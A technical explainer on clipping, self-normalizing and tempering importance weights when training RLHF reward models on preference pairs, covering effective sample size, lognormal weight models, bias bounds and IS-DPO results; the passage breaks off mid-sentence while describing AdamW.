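# Clipping, self-normalizing and tempering importance weights in reward model training

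## Why the weights on preference pairs vary so much

A reward model is a neural network trained to score a language model's responses in line with human preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses reward models to adapt language models to what people want, and is a common way of doing so. Developers first fine-tune the language model on example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and train the reward model on those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

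During reinforcement learning, the language model moves away from the version that wrote the labeled responses, while the labels stay the same. Importance weighting, a standard statistical correction for this mismatch, multiplies each comparison's loss by the comparison's probability under the new language model divided by its probability under the old one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) is the main published application to reward models. These ratios can differ by many orders of magnitude between comparisons, in which case a handful of comparisons determines what the reward model learns. Clipping, self-normalization and tempering limit the extreme ratios but introduce some systematic error.

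### Learning from pairs

Write x for a prompt, a for a response and r(x, a) for the reward model's score. Most reward models rest on an assumption from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons: the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between two hidden scores,

P(a₁ preferred to a₀ | x) = σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

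The Bradley-Terry loss on a labeled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the person actually made. With a_w for the preferred ("winning") response and a_l for the rejected one, it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, a_w) − r(x, a_l)).

The loss on a preference pair depends only on the margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin lies between −1 and 0 for an unweighted pair. A weight multiplies the slope, so a pair with weight w has a slope between −w and 0.

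The data policy, μ, is the language model that wrote the labeled responses, and the target policy, π, is the one on whose outputs the reward model should be accurate. Ordinary training finds the reward model that fits best on average over responses from μ. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this model may not be the best fit over responses from π, even with unlimited data, because there may be no setting of the network's parameters that reproduces human preferences everywhere, which statisticians call misspecification. A network with limited flexibility fits most closely where μ's responses are concentrated. How much weighting can help a very flexible network is disputed. With finite data, the reward model has also seen few labels for the kind of response that π now favors, because μ rarely wrote it.

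Ackermann and colleagues show the effect in a toy problem where a "response" is a point in the plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model has a single hidden layer of four units. It ranks pairs from the initial policy well, but its accuracy on pairs from the current policy falls quickly as that policy moves. The true reward rises for a while and then falls. The network is deliberately small, so the example makes the mechanism clear but doesn't show how large the effect is in a language model.

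### The weight of a pair

Suppose a developer has pairs from μ and wants the average loss over pairs from π. Multiplying and dividing by the data probability gives the identity behind all importance weighting:

average of loss under π = average of (w × loss) under μ, where w = P_π(pair) / P_μ(pair).

For preference data the ratio simplifies a good deal. The probability of finding a given labeled pair in the dataset is the probability of the prompt, times the probability that μ writes each of the two responses, times the probability that a person prefers a_w to a_l. Under π the expression is the same with π in place of μ. So

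w = [P(x) π(a_w | x) π(a_l | x) P(a_w preferred | x)] / [P(x) μ(a_w | x) μ(a_l | x) P(a_w preferred | x)]

and the prompt and label terms cancel, leaving

w = π(a_w | x) π(a_l | x) / [μ(a_w | x) μ(a_l | x)].

The weight on a preference pair is the product of the two responses' importance ratios. It does not depend on which response won, and computing it takes only two forward passes over each response, with no new labels or samples.

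The cancellation rests on a few assumptions. The labeling rule must stay fixed, so that people given the same prompt and the same two responses choose in the same way whichever policy wrote them. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) calls this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the rule from inputs to labels does not. If the developer recruits different annotators or rewrites the guidelines between rounds, no ratio of response probabilities can correct for the difference. The prompts must also come from the same distribution, or a factor for the prompts stays in the weight. Finally, the developer must know μ's probability for every response in the dataset, which rules out preference data of mixed or unknown origin.

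The remaining assumption is shared support, meaning that μ must give some probability to every response that π can produce. A language model that samples from its full softmax output satisfies this, since softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Sampling schemes that discard improbable tokens violate it, because the true μ then has zeros, and reweighting can't recover responses that μ could never produce. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios across the sciences, distinguish this missing support from thin overlap, where μ gives every response some probability but gives some responses very little. Language models usually have thin overlap, so the weights exist and the identity above holds exactly, but the weights are very uneven.

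### Why length makes it worse

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The log-weight of a pair is therefore

log w = Σ [log π(token | what came before) − log μ(token | what came before)],

summed over every token of both responses. If the terms were independent and each had variance v, a pair with T tokens in all would have a log-weight of variance vT. Real tokens depend on one another, which can speed the growth or slow it, but a long response generally offers more places for the two policies to disagree.

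A coin-flip example shows how the variance of the weights grows with response length. Suppose a response is 100 coin flips, with a fair coin for μ and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time for π. This adapts a binomial example from Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), *The sample size required in importance sampling*, to a sequence. Each head contributes a ratio of 1.4 and each tail 0.6. The average squared ratio under μ is 1.16 for one flip, slightly above the 1 that identical coins would give. For 100 flips it is 1.16 to the power 100, or about 2.8 million, and for a pair of such sequences it is about 8 trillion. Chen and colleagues state the general rule that, for independent, identically distributed steps, the second moment of the whole ratio is the one-step second moment raised to the power of the length.

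The exponent grows at that rate only if all tokens contribute about equally. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) stress in *Importance Sampling* that a large number of terms does not by itself make the method fail; if later terms matter less and less, adding more of them does little harm. For example, if reinforcement learning changed only how responses open, the weights on longer responses would not vary much more than those on shorter ones.

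### Bias, variance and effective sample size

A weighted average of losses over n pairs is an estimate that would change with a different set of n pairs. Its bias is the difference between its average over all such datasets and the true value under π. Its variance is the spread of the estimates around their own average, and its mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The unweighted average has a small variance, but it estimates the loss under μ instead of π, so more data from μ doesn't remove its bias. The weighted average is unbiased, but its variance can be very large.

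An unbiased importance-weighted estimate is right on average over all possible datasets, but it can be far off on any one of them. When the weights are very skewed, most datasets contain none of the rare pairs with very large weights and give an estimate that is too low, while a few contain one and give an estimate that is far too high. Kimura and Hino mention experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016) in which several importance-weighted estimates consistently understated the true error, as a skewed estimator would in a typical run.

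The customary summary of how uneven a set of weights is goes by the name of effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size is n when all n weights are equal, k when k weights are equal and the rest are zero, and never less than 1. The idea goes back to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong. It is meant to be the number of direct draws from π that would give an estimate with the same variance as n weighted draws from μ. The exact number depends on variances that nobody can compute, and *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows how the formula approximates it. The derivation neglects the bias of the self-normalized estimate (the version that divides by the sum of the weights), approximates its variance by a Taylor expansion, and drops a remainder that involves the quantity being averaged. For weights whose mean is 1, this yields n / (1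 + variance of w). Replacing the mean and the second moment by sample averages gives the formula above.

Because the remainder is dropped, the ESS does not depend on the loss. The same weights, with the same ESS, may work well for averaging one function and badly for another. Elvira and colleagues consider it a major defect that the ESS cannot fall below 1 even when the true variance is infinite. For a reward model, the ESS is best taken as a rough count of the pairs driving the training, and it is known to overestimate.

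### The lognormal model

The log-weight log w is a sum of many small terms, so a natural first approximation is to treat it as normal under the data policy, with mean m and variance s². The weight w is then lognormal.

- Weights must average 1 under μ, since each is a ratio of probabilities that both sum to 1. A lognormal variable has mean exp(m + s²/2), so m = −s²/2. The typical weight is below 1, and the more the weights vary, the further below.
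- Under π, which favors pairs in proportion to their weight, log w is again normal with variance s², but its mean is +s²/2.
- The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖μ) is the average of log w under π. It measures how far π has drifted from μ, in nats when the logarithm is natural. Here it equals s²/2.
- The second moment of w under μ is exp(2m + 2s²) = exp(s²). Since ESS/n approaches one over the second moment as n grows, ESS/n = exp(−s²), which is also exp(−2 KL).

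Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, obtains the same factor exp(s²) for the loss of effective sample when log-weights are Gaussian.

If the target policy drifts by 5 nats per response, a 100-token response averages 0.05 nats per token, and the token ratios typically differ from 1 by a factor of only about 1.4. This drift is modest, since Ackermann and colleagues plot their summarization results against a divergence axis that extends to 80. A pair holds two independently sampled responses, so the drift is 10 nats per pair and s² = 20. Then ESS/n = exp(−20), or about 2×10⁻⁹, and a developer would need about 485 million labeled pairs to have the equivalent of one pair from π.

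The lognormal model is only a rough approximation in the tails, which largely determine the second moment. In the coin-flip example, the log-weight has variance 17.9 under μ, so the model predicts an ESS/n of 1.6×10⁻⁸. The exact value is 3.6×10⁻⁷, about 22 times higher. The model gets the direction and rough scale right, but its estimates are not precise.

### Two answers to how many pairs are enough

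Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a sample of roughly exp(KL(π‖μ)) is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate importance-weighted average, provided that log w stays close to its mean under π. At 10 nats per pair, that is about 22,000 pairs, compared with 485 million from the ESS formula. For the 100 coin flips, it is about 3,700, compared with 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis take this gap as evidence that variance is a poor guide to the sample size.

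In the lognormal model, log-weights centre on 10 under π. Pairs with weights above e¹⁰ carry half of π's probability, but only about four in a million pairs from μ have weights that large. A dataset has to contain some of these pairs to estimate an average under π. Almost all of the theoretical variance comes from pairs with log-weights around 30, which μ produces about twice in 10¹⁹ draws. In practice no dataset will contain one, but π almost never produces them either, so an estimate can be good without them.

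Even so, 22,000 pairs may be too few. The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis determines the required sample size only up to a factor of exp(O(s)) in either direction, where s is the typical fluctuation of the log-weight. Here s is about 4.5, so an extra s in the exponent multiplies the required sample by nearly 90. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closes this margin with an exact condition. As the problem grows harder, the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a draw from the target becomes negligible compared with n. This is because the weights should average 1, and a single pair whose weight exceeds n adds more than 1 to that average. If π often produces such pairs, n weighted draws from μ cannot represent π.

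The table below shows the condition applied to the example with 10 nats per pair. The second row uses the number of training pairs that Ackermann and colleagues generated for their language-model experiments.

| Pairs in the dataset (n) | Share of π's probability on pairs with weight above n | n × exp(−s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 22,026, or exp(KL) | 50% | 0.00005 |
| 278,496 | 29% | 0.0006 |
| 1.9 million, or exp(KL + s) | 16% | 0.004 |
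| 485 million, or exp(2 KL) | 1.3% | 1 |

The last column falls below 1 in the first three rows, but a measured ESS cannot be less than 1. On a real dataset of 278,496 pairs, the measured ESS would be far higher than the formula's value, because the weights that make up the second moment would be missing from the data.

Both sample sizes are correct, but they apply to different measures of error and different classes of functions. Chatterjee and Diaconis bound the average absolute error for functions whose square has a finite average under π. Agapiou and colleagues bound the mean squared error for bounded functions, and their bound is proportional to the second moment of the weights divided by n. They also cite a proof that a sample size proportional to that second moment is necessary for accuracy across all functions whose square has a bounded average under μ, a class that includes functions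 concentrated on responses that are rare under μ. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) uses one general inequality to derive necessary sample sizes in terms of either measure of distance.

The milder requirement is probably more relevant for reward models, since the Bradley-Terry loss is bounded when the scores are bounded and developers care about typical runs. It is still hard to meet. At a drift of 5 nats per response, a dataset of a few hundred thousand pairs is borderline for using raw weights. At 10 nats per response, exp(KL) alone is 485 million pairs, which makes raw weighting impractical even under the milder requirement.

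### Five pairs

A made-up dataset of five pairs, with log-weights −4, −1, 0, 1 and 4, illustrates how such weights affect training.

| Log-weight | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.03% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 93% |

The weights sum to 58.7 and their squares to 2,989, so the ESS is 58.7² / 2,989 = 1.15. Five labels are doing the work of little more than one. (The log-weights average 0 for ease of arithmetic; in the lognormal model they would average −s²/2.)

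At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to its margin has a magnitude of half the pair's weight. That is 27.3 for the last pair and 2.1 for the other four combined. The reward model has to score the preferred response in the last pair about 3.2 points above the rejected one before that pair's gradient is as small as the other four combined, assuming their margins are still zero. If the annotator mislabeled the last pair, the model mostly learns the mistake.

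If instead the last pair had never been sampled, the ESS of the remaining four would be 1.98, so the ESS improves even though the dataset has lost the response pair most typical of π. Neal gave a general warning that the sample variance of the weights can be small while the estimates are wildly inaccurate.

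## Capping the largest weights by clipping or truncation

In the five-pair example, one label holds 93% of the total weight. The most direct remedy is to pick a cap c and replace each pair's importance weight w with min(w, c) before training, so that any weight above c becomes c.

### Clipping, trimming and truncation

One-sided clipping, or capping, is the rule min(w, c). Two-sided clipping adds a floor, so that every weight lies between a lower limit a and an upper limit b:

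clip(w, a, b) = min(max(w, a), b).

Flooring the weights does little to reduce the variance, because small weights contribute little to it. The floor preserves some influence for pairs that the target policy now almost never generates.

Trimming keeps w when w ≤ c and otherwise sets it to zero. A pair just under the cutoff can therefore be the most influential in the dataset while a pair just over it has no influence, a jump that clipping avoids.

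In general statistics, truncating a distribution means removing values beyond a limit, but in importance sampling "truncation" often means capping them. Edward Ionides's *Truncated Importance Sampling* (2008) replaces large weights with the cap, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses "clipping" and "truncated importance weighting" for the same operation. The 2025 paper's formula takes the maximum of the weight and the cap, which would set a lower limit on the weights. It should almost certainly take the minimum, because the abstract and the discussion of the cap both describe an upper limit.

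### The bias of a capped loss

Write ℓ for the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair, and (z)₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Capping takes (w − c)₊ off each weight, so the average loss changes by

E_μ[w ℓ] − E_μ[min(w, c) ℓ] = E_μ[(w − c)₊ ℓ].

The loss is never negative, so the capped loss can only underestimate the true loss under π. If C is the largest value the loss can take, the bias is at most C × E_μ[(w − c)₊]. More data from μ does not reduce this bias.

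Clipping the weights at c removes E_π[(1 − c/w)₊ ℓ], an average over the target policy's pairs, from the expected loss. A pair with weight w > c keeps only the fraction c/w of its proper contribution, so a pair at twice the cap loses half and a pair at ten times the cap loses 90%. The pairs that lose most are those that π favors most strongly relative to μ, which are the responses the correction was meant to emphasize. Because the cap shrinks only some of the weights, it can move the loss's minimizer, which multiplying every weight by the same constant would not do.

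The capped loss is also an exact importance-weighted loss for a different target. Since min(w, c) × μ = min(π, cμ), the new target equals π wherever π is at most cμ, and cμ elsewhere. As c grows, the target approaches π. If c is below the smallest weight in the dataset, every pair has the same weight and training is unweighted.

### The variance that a cap removes

The gain is a limit on the second moment that doesn't depend on how far the policy has drifted. A capped weight is at most c and also at most w, so its square is at most c × w. Therefore

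E_μ[(min(w, c) ℓ)²] ≤ c C² E_μ[w] = c C²,

because importance weights average 1. The variance of the average over n pairs is then at most cC²/n. A cruder argument, which uses only the fact that the capped weight never exceeds c, would give c²C²/n.

If the reward model's scores stay between −B and B, the margin is at least −2B and C = log(1 + e^(2B)), which is about 10 for B = 5.

The lognormal model from the previous section shows the trade-off. Suppose π has drifted from μ by 1 nat per response. That is 2 nats per pair, which gives a log-weight variance of 4.

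| Cap | Share of the total weight removed | Second moment of the weights | ESS/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.23 | 43% |
| 5 | 40% | 1.7 | 22% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.3 | 15% |
| 100 | 5% | 18 | 5% |
| none | 0% | 55 | 1.8% |

A cap of 5 changes the weights of only 3.6% of the pairs that μ generates, but those pairs make up 58% of what π generates, so the cap removes 40% of the total weight. A cap of 100 removes only 5% of the weight and still cuts the second moment to a third of its uncapped value. ESS rises steadily as the cap falls and is highest for unweighted training, so it does not measure which cap is best.

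### The five pairs with a cap of 5

With a cap of 5, the weights in the five-pair dataset become 0.018, 0.37, 1, 2.72 and 5. Their sum is 9.10 and the sum of their squares is 33.5, so the ESS rises from 1.15 to 2.47.

The last pair's share of the total weight falls from 93% to 55%. At the start of training, its gradient with respect to the margin is 2.5, down from 27.3 with the raw weights, while the other four pairs have a combined gradient of 2.1. The last pair's gradient falls to 2.1 once the reward model scores its preferred response 0.36 points above the rejected one, compared with 3.2 points under the raw weights. A mislabeled last pair would still do damage, but the other labels can now do more to counteract it.

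The last pair also keeps only 9% of its original weight, and it is the pair most typical of π. If its label is right and similar responses are common under the target policy, the reward model learns much less from it than it would with the full weight. Trimming at the same cutoff would delete the pair, giving a lower ESS than clipping (1.98) and more bias. Clipping on both sides to the range 0.8 to 1.2 gives an ESS of 4.84 out of a possible 5, but the result is then almost the same as using no weights.

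### Bounds that depend on the largest weight

Ackermann and colleagues prove a guarantee for importance-weighted reward models in which the largest weight plays the central part. Let W be an upper limit on the weights, θ̃ the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on n pairs, and θ* the best parameters available for pairs from π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_π(θ̃) − L_π(θ*) ≤ 4W R_n(F) + W C √((2/n) ln(2/δ)).

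Here L_π is the average loss over pairs from π, and R_n(F) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network's possible margins can fit random plus and minus signs on n pairs. For networks with bounded parameters, R_n(F) shrinks as n grows. The proof is the standard argument for unweighted training with two constants changed. The weighted loss can be as large as WC instead of C, and its slope in the margin can be as steep as W instead of 1. Each term in the bound therefore gains one factor of W, and setting W = 1 recovers the unweighted guarantee.

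Some numbers show how weak the guarantee is for raw weights. Take the 278,496 training pairs of the language-model experiments, C = 10 and δ = 0.05. The confidence term (the one with the square root) is then about 0.05 × W. At a drift of 1 nat per response, the lognormal model puts the largest weight in a dataset of this size at around 1,000, so the confidence term exceeds 50 on a loss that cannot exceed 10. (A lognormal weight has no upper limit at all, so the theorem strictly doesn't apply, and the largest observed weight is a generous stand-in for W.)

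Capping replaces W by c in both terms and adds the bias. Because the capped loss never exceeds the true loss, the bias enters only once:

L_π(θ̃_c) − L_π(θ*) ≤ 4c R_n(F) + c C √((2/n) ln(2/δ)) + C E_μ[(w − c)₊],

where θ̃_c minimizes the capped loss on the data. In the example, a cap of 10 gives a confidence term of 0.5 and a bias term of 2.8. A cap of 100 gives 5.1 and 0.5. Both totals are far better than 50, though neither is much of a promise when an untrained reward model that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.69. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities trade against each other than for predicting the error of a particular model.

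### Bounds that depend on the second moment

The factor W is pessimistic because it treats every pair as though it might carry the largest weight. Corinna Cortes, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), replaced most of that dependence with the second moment. For a single model fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, the true loss under π exceeds the weighted average by no more than

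2W ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E_μ[w²] ln(1/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The largest weight is now divided by n and not by √n, so it matters much less in a large dataset. The leading term grows with the square root of the second moment. At a drift of 1 nat per response that square root is about 7.4 for raw weights, where the largest weight is about 1,000, and a cap of 10 lowers it to 1.8.

Developers use the data to choose a reward model, so they need a bound that covers more than a single model fixed in advance. Cortes and colleagues also give a bound that holds for every model in a class at once. It requires only that the weights have a finite second moment, so they may be unbounded, but the error shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). They extend the bound to training with any substitute weight u in place of w, which adds the term |E_μ[(w − u) ℓ]|. When u = min(w,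 c), this term is exactly the clipping bias.

Ionides recommended raising the cap with the size of the dataset, using c = √n for weights that average 1. By the second-moment argument above, the variance is then at most C²/√n, which goes to zero as n grows. The bias also goes to zero, because the cap eventually exceeds any given weight. The capped average therefore converges even when the raw weights have infinite variance.

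A finite second moment gives another reason to use the square root. For any weight, (w − c)₊ is at most w²/(4c), so the bias is at most C E_μ[w²]/(4c). With c = √n, the square of this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as the variance of an ordinary average. With a cap that grows more slowly, such as the cube root of n, the squared bound shrinks more slowly than the variance.

For 278,496 pairs, the √n rule gives a cap of about 528. In the lognormal model, that cap removes only 0.7% of the total weight at a drift of 1 nat per response, but 73% at 5 nats. The rule's guarantee is asymptotic, and a few hundred thousand pairs is far too few to rely on it at the higher drift. Ionides also studied estimating a single average, which is easier than choosing among reward models, so √n is at best a starting point for choosing a cap here.

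### Capped weights in direct alignment

The fullest published test of capped pair weights on language models comes from work on direct alignment algorithms, which skip the reward model and train the language model itself on preference pairs. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the Bradley-Terry loss but defines the score of a response as β log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)). Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the fine-tuned model from which training starts, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps π close to π_ref.

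Nguyen and colleagues argue that DPO becomes less effective at keeping π close to π_ref as π moves away. For small changes, part of the DPO loss acts like a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π_ref, but only if the pairs are sampled from the current π. With old pairs, the penalty can even raise the probability of responses that don't appear in the data. To correct this, they multiply each pair's loss by the same product of ratios as in reward modeling, with π_ref in place of μ, and cap the product at ε. They call the method IS-DPO when the underlying loss is DPO.

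The main experiment tested IS-DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, starting from Llama-3.2-3B. A gold reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B supplied the preference labels and judged the results. It agreed with held-out human preferences 75.2% of the time. Training lasted two epochs at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with three random seeds. At β = 0.01, which constrains the model least to stay near π_ref, all the competing methods except χ-PO drifted far from π_ref and got worse. Several reached their best win rate after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level, and its KL divergence from π_ref settled at roughly 30 nats (a square root of about 5.5).

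In a sweep over the cap, log ε = 1.0 gave the highest win rate, about 92%. Nguyen and colleagues explain the result as a balance, because a small cap prevents useful updates and a large one lets a few pairs dominate. If the logarithm is natural, the best cap is only about 2.7. No pair can then count for more than 2.7 times its unweighted amount, so the weights work mainly by reducing the influence of some pairs.

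The gains on dialogue data were smaller. After one epoch at β = 0.05 on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, IS-DPO won 84.6% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses according to a trained reward model, and 74.0% according to gpt-4o-mini. Plain DPO won 81.8% and 71.1%. When trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, IS-DPO scored 6.33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 5.81% for DPO and 6.85% for χ-PO, and 5.44 on MT-Bench, against 5.39 for DPO. The benchmark scores have no error bars, and a gap of 0.05 on MT-Bench is too small to mean much. Other language models wrote the responses in both datasets, so ratios that use π_ref in place of the true data policy only approximate the importance weights.

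These results may not carry over to reward models, because the weights behave differently during training. In IS-DPO the weights depend on the model being trained. As π moves away from π_ref, the old pairs become improbable under π, their weights fall towards zero, and the updates shrink. Nguyen and colleagues measured this decline in the average ratio and describe it as an implicit form of early stopping. A floor on the weights, as in their printed formula, would have prevented this decline. Much of the benefit at β = 0.01 may come from this feedback rather than from a better estimate of the loss under π.

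Both language models are frozen while the reward model trains, so a pair's importance weight is the same in every epoch. A pair with a large weight keeps having a large effect on training until the reward model has fitted it. The cap therefore serves only to limit variance, and there is no particular reason to expect the best cap for IS-DPO to be the best for a reward model.

### The gradient bias after two-sided clipping

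Training follows gradients, so the bias of the gradient matters more directly than the bias of the loss. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, bound it for clipped ratios in a different setting. Reinforcement learning systems often generate text with a fast serving program and compute gradients with a separate training program. The two programs round numbers differently, so identical network parameters give slightly different token probabilities. Wu and Xu correct for the mismatch with a ratio w for each token, clipped to the range from 1 − k to 1 + k. (They write c for the half-width k.)

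They show that the size of the remaining gradient bias is at most

A G × E[(|w − 1| − k)₊],

where A limits the advantage (the learning signal attached to each token) and G limits the gradient of the token's log-probability. The average runs over prompts and over tokens from the serving program. At k = 0 the ratios are all 1 and the bound is that of the uncorrected gradient. It falls as k widens, fastest at first, and reaches zero once k exceeds the largest deviation of any ratio from 1.

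The same reasoning bounds the gradient bias for reward models when the weights have a one-sided cap c. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the margin is at most 1 in absolute value, so if the norm of the margin's gradient with respect to the network's parameters is at most G, the gradient bias is at most G × E_μ[(w − c)₊]. The expected excess weight above the cap therefore limits the bias of both the gradient and the loss.

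Wu and Xu's measurements illustrate how the remaining bias depends on the spread of the ratios. They used the first token that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, generated for each of 500 questions. The figures below give the bias as a percentage of the size of the correct gradient, where gradients are taken with respect to the model's output scores and use an artificial advantage.

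| Serving program | Middle 98% of sampled ratios | No correction | k = 0.05 | k = 0.10 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, 16-bit (BF16) | 0.89 to 1.12 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Hugging Face, 8-bit weights | 0.61 to 1.56 | 11.4% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| Hugging Face, 16-bit, unfused attention | 0.15 to 1.97 | 28.2% | 25.7% | 23.2% | 18.6% |

A narrow clip removes nearly all of the bias when the ratios rarely leave the clipping range, but only about a third of it when they often do. Pair weights in reward modeling vary much more widely than the ratios in the last row. Even at 1 nat of drift per response, the middle 98% of weights in the lognormal model run from about 0.001 to 14. Wu and Xu's result also covers only single tokens. Clipping each token's ratio before multiplying the ratios into a response's weight is a separate operation that introduces its own bias.

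### A sweep of caps in ad evaluation

*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares several caps for training a reward model. They train the model on logged ad impressions and use it to predict how well new ad-ranking policies would perform. The reward is the probability of a click, so the loss applies to single impressions and not to pairs. The model still learns from one policy's choices and has to be accurate on another's. They therefore weight each impression by its probability under a mixture of the candidate policies divided by its probability under the logging policy, and cap the weight at c. The ratios are not known exactly, so they estimate them with a classifier that predicts which policy produced an impression.

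In their simulator, they trained the reward model on 20,000 impressions and repeated each setting with 50 random seeds. They varied how far the candidates strayed from the logging policy by setting the ESS/n of the true ratios to values between 0.25 and 0.85. With a cap of 100, weighting cut the average error in a policy's predicted value from 7.2% to 2.7% where overlap was low (ESS/n below 0.4), and from 2.6% to 1.9% in the middle range. Where overlap was high, weighting raised the error from 1.6% to 1.9%.

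They then repeated the experiment with caps of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100. The error was nearly the same for 10, 20 and 100 at every level of overlap. A cap of 1 removes all up-weighting, and at low overlap it left the model close to the unweighted one. It was best only at high overlap, where there was little shift to correct.

The lognormal model may explain the flat stretch between caps of 10 and 100. At an ESS/n of 0.25, the lowest in the experiment, a cap of 1 removes 44% of the total weight, but a cap of 10 removes only about 3%, so raising it further can restore very little. Clipping can remove much more of the weight for language models after reinforcement learning. At a drift of 5 nats per response, a cap of 10 removes 93% and a cap of 100 removes 83%, so neither is close to the raw correction.

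Malmir and colleagues' error bound includes the same excess weight, E[(w − c)₊], and a term for errors in the estimated ratios. They note that with a fixed cap, the excess-weight term vanishes with more data only if the true ratio never exceeds the cap. When the data policy is known, reward modeling avoids the estimation error, but a fixed cap leaves the same bias.

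## Self-normalization, or dividing weights by their total

Self-normalization divides every weight in a group of pairs by the group's total or mean weight, whereas a cap changes only the largest weights. Using one divisor for the whole dataset barely affects reward model training, but using a separate divisor for each small batch or each prompt changes what the model learns.

### The self-normalized average

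Take a fixed reward model and n pairs from μ, with weights wᵢ and losses ℓᵢ. The ordinary weighted average and the self-normalized one are

L̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ and L̂_SN = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Importance weights average 1 under μ, so the ordinary and self-normalized weighted averages agree on a large enough dataset, but they can be far apart on a small or skewed one. An untrained reward model has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every pair, so its average loss under π is also log 2. In the five-pair dataset, the weights sum to 58.7, so the ordinary weighted average is 58.7 × 0.69 / 5 = 8.1, while the self-normalized average is exactly log 2.

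*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes how the two estimators differ in general. L̂_SN is a weighted mean of the observed losses, so it always lies within their range, and adding a constant to every loss raises the estimate by that constant. L̂ has neither property on a finite dataset.

L̂_SN is biased, however, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Write L for the true loss under π. A second-order expansion of the ratio around the true means gives

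bias of L̂_SN ≈ −(1/n) E_μ[w²(ℓ − L)],

variance of L̂_SN ≈ (1/n) E_μ[w²(ℓ − L)²].

The bias shrinks like 1/n and the standard error like 1/√n, so random error dominates in a large dataset. The bias is negative when the pairs with the largest weights have above-average losses. A reward model trained on μ's responses probably has higher losses on those pairs, so the self-normalized average will tend to understate its loss.

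The ordinary average L̂ has variance (1/n)(E_μ[w²ℓ²] − L²). Self-normalization replaces the loss ℓ with its distance from the mean loss L, which greatly reduces the variance when the weights vary much more than the losses. It can increase the variance when the losses on the heavily weighted pairs are close to zero, because those pairs add almost nothing to the variance of L̂ but still add to the variance of L̂_SN through their distance from L.

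Swaminathan and Joachims prove that L̂_SN converges to L with probability 1 as n grows, because its numerator divided by n tends to L and its denominator divided by n tends to 1. The proof assumes only that μ gives some probability to every possible response. The 1/n rate is less useful in practice. Under the lognormal model, E_μ[w²] is about 485 million at a drift of 5 nats per response, so the expansion only describes datasets larger than anyone will collect. With n = 1, the weight cancels and L̂_SN is the loss on one pair from μ, so its average is the unweighted loss.

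### One normalizer for the whole dataset

The weights stay the same in every epoch, so a developer can compute their mean, w̄, in advance. Dividing every weight by w̄ doesn't change the minimizer. It doesn't change the ESS either, because the common factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. In the five-pair dataset, the last pair still has 93% of the total weight.

The factor does matter for training settings that have their own scale. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so its steps are 11.7 times as long with the raw weights of the five pairs, whose mean is 11.7, as with normalized ones. A penalty on the size of the parameters is 11.7 times weaker relative to the loss. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold, takes effect more often.

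The mean weight can also fall far below 1. Under the lognormal model with a drift of 10 nats per response, the weights in a dataset of 278,496 pairs typically average a few hundredths, because the dataset lacks the rare pairs that would bring the average up to 1. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate tuned on unweighted data would then learn very slowly. Either normalizing the weights or raising the learning rate would fix this.

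Most developers train large networks with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer that cancels nearly all of this. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of recent squared gradients, and takes a step of

learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

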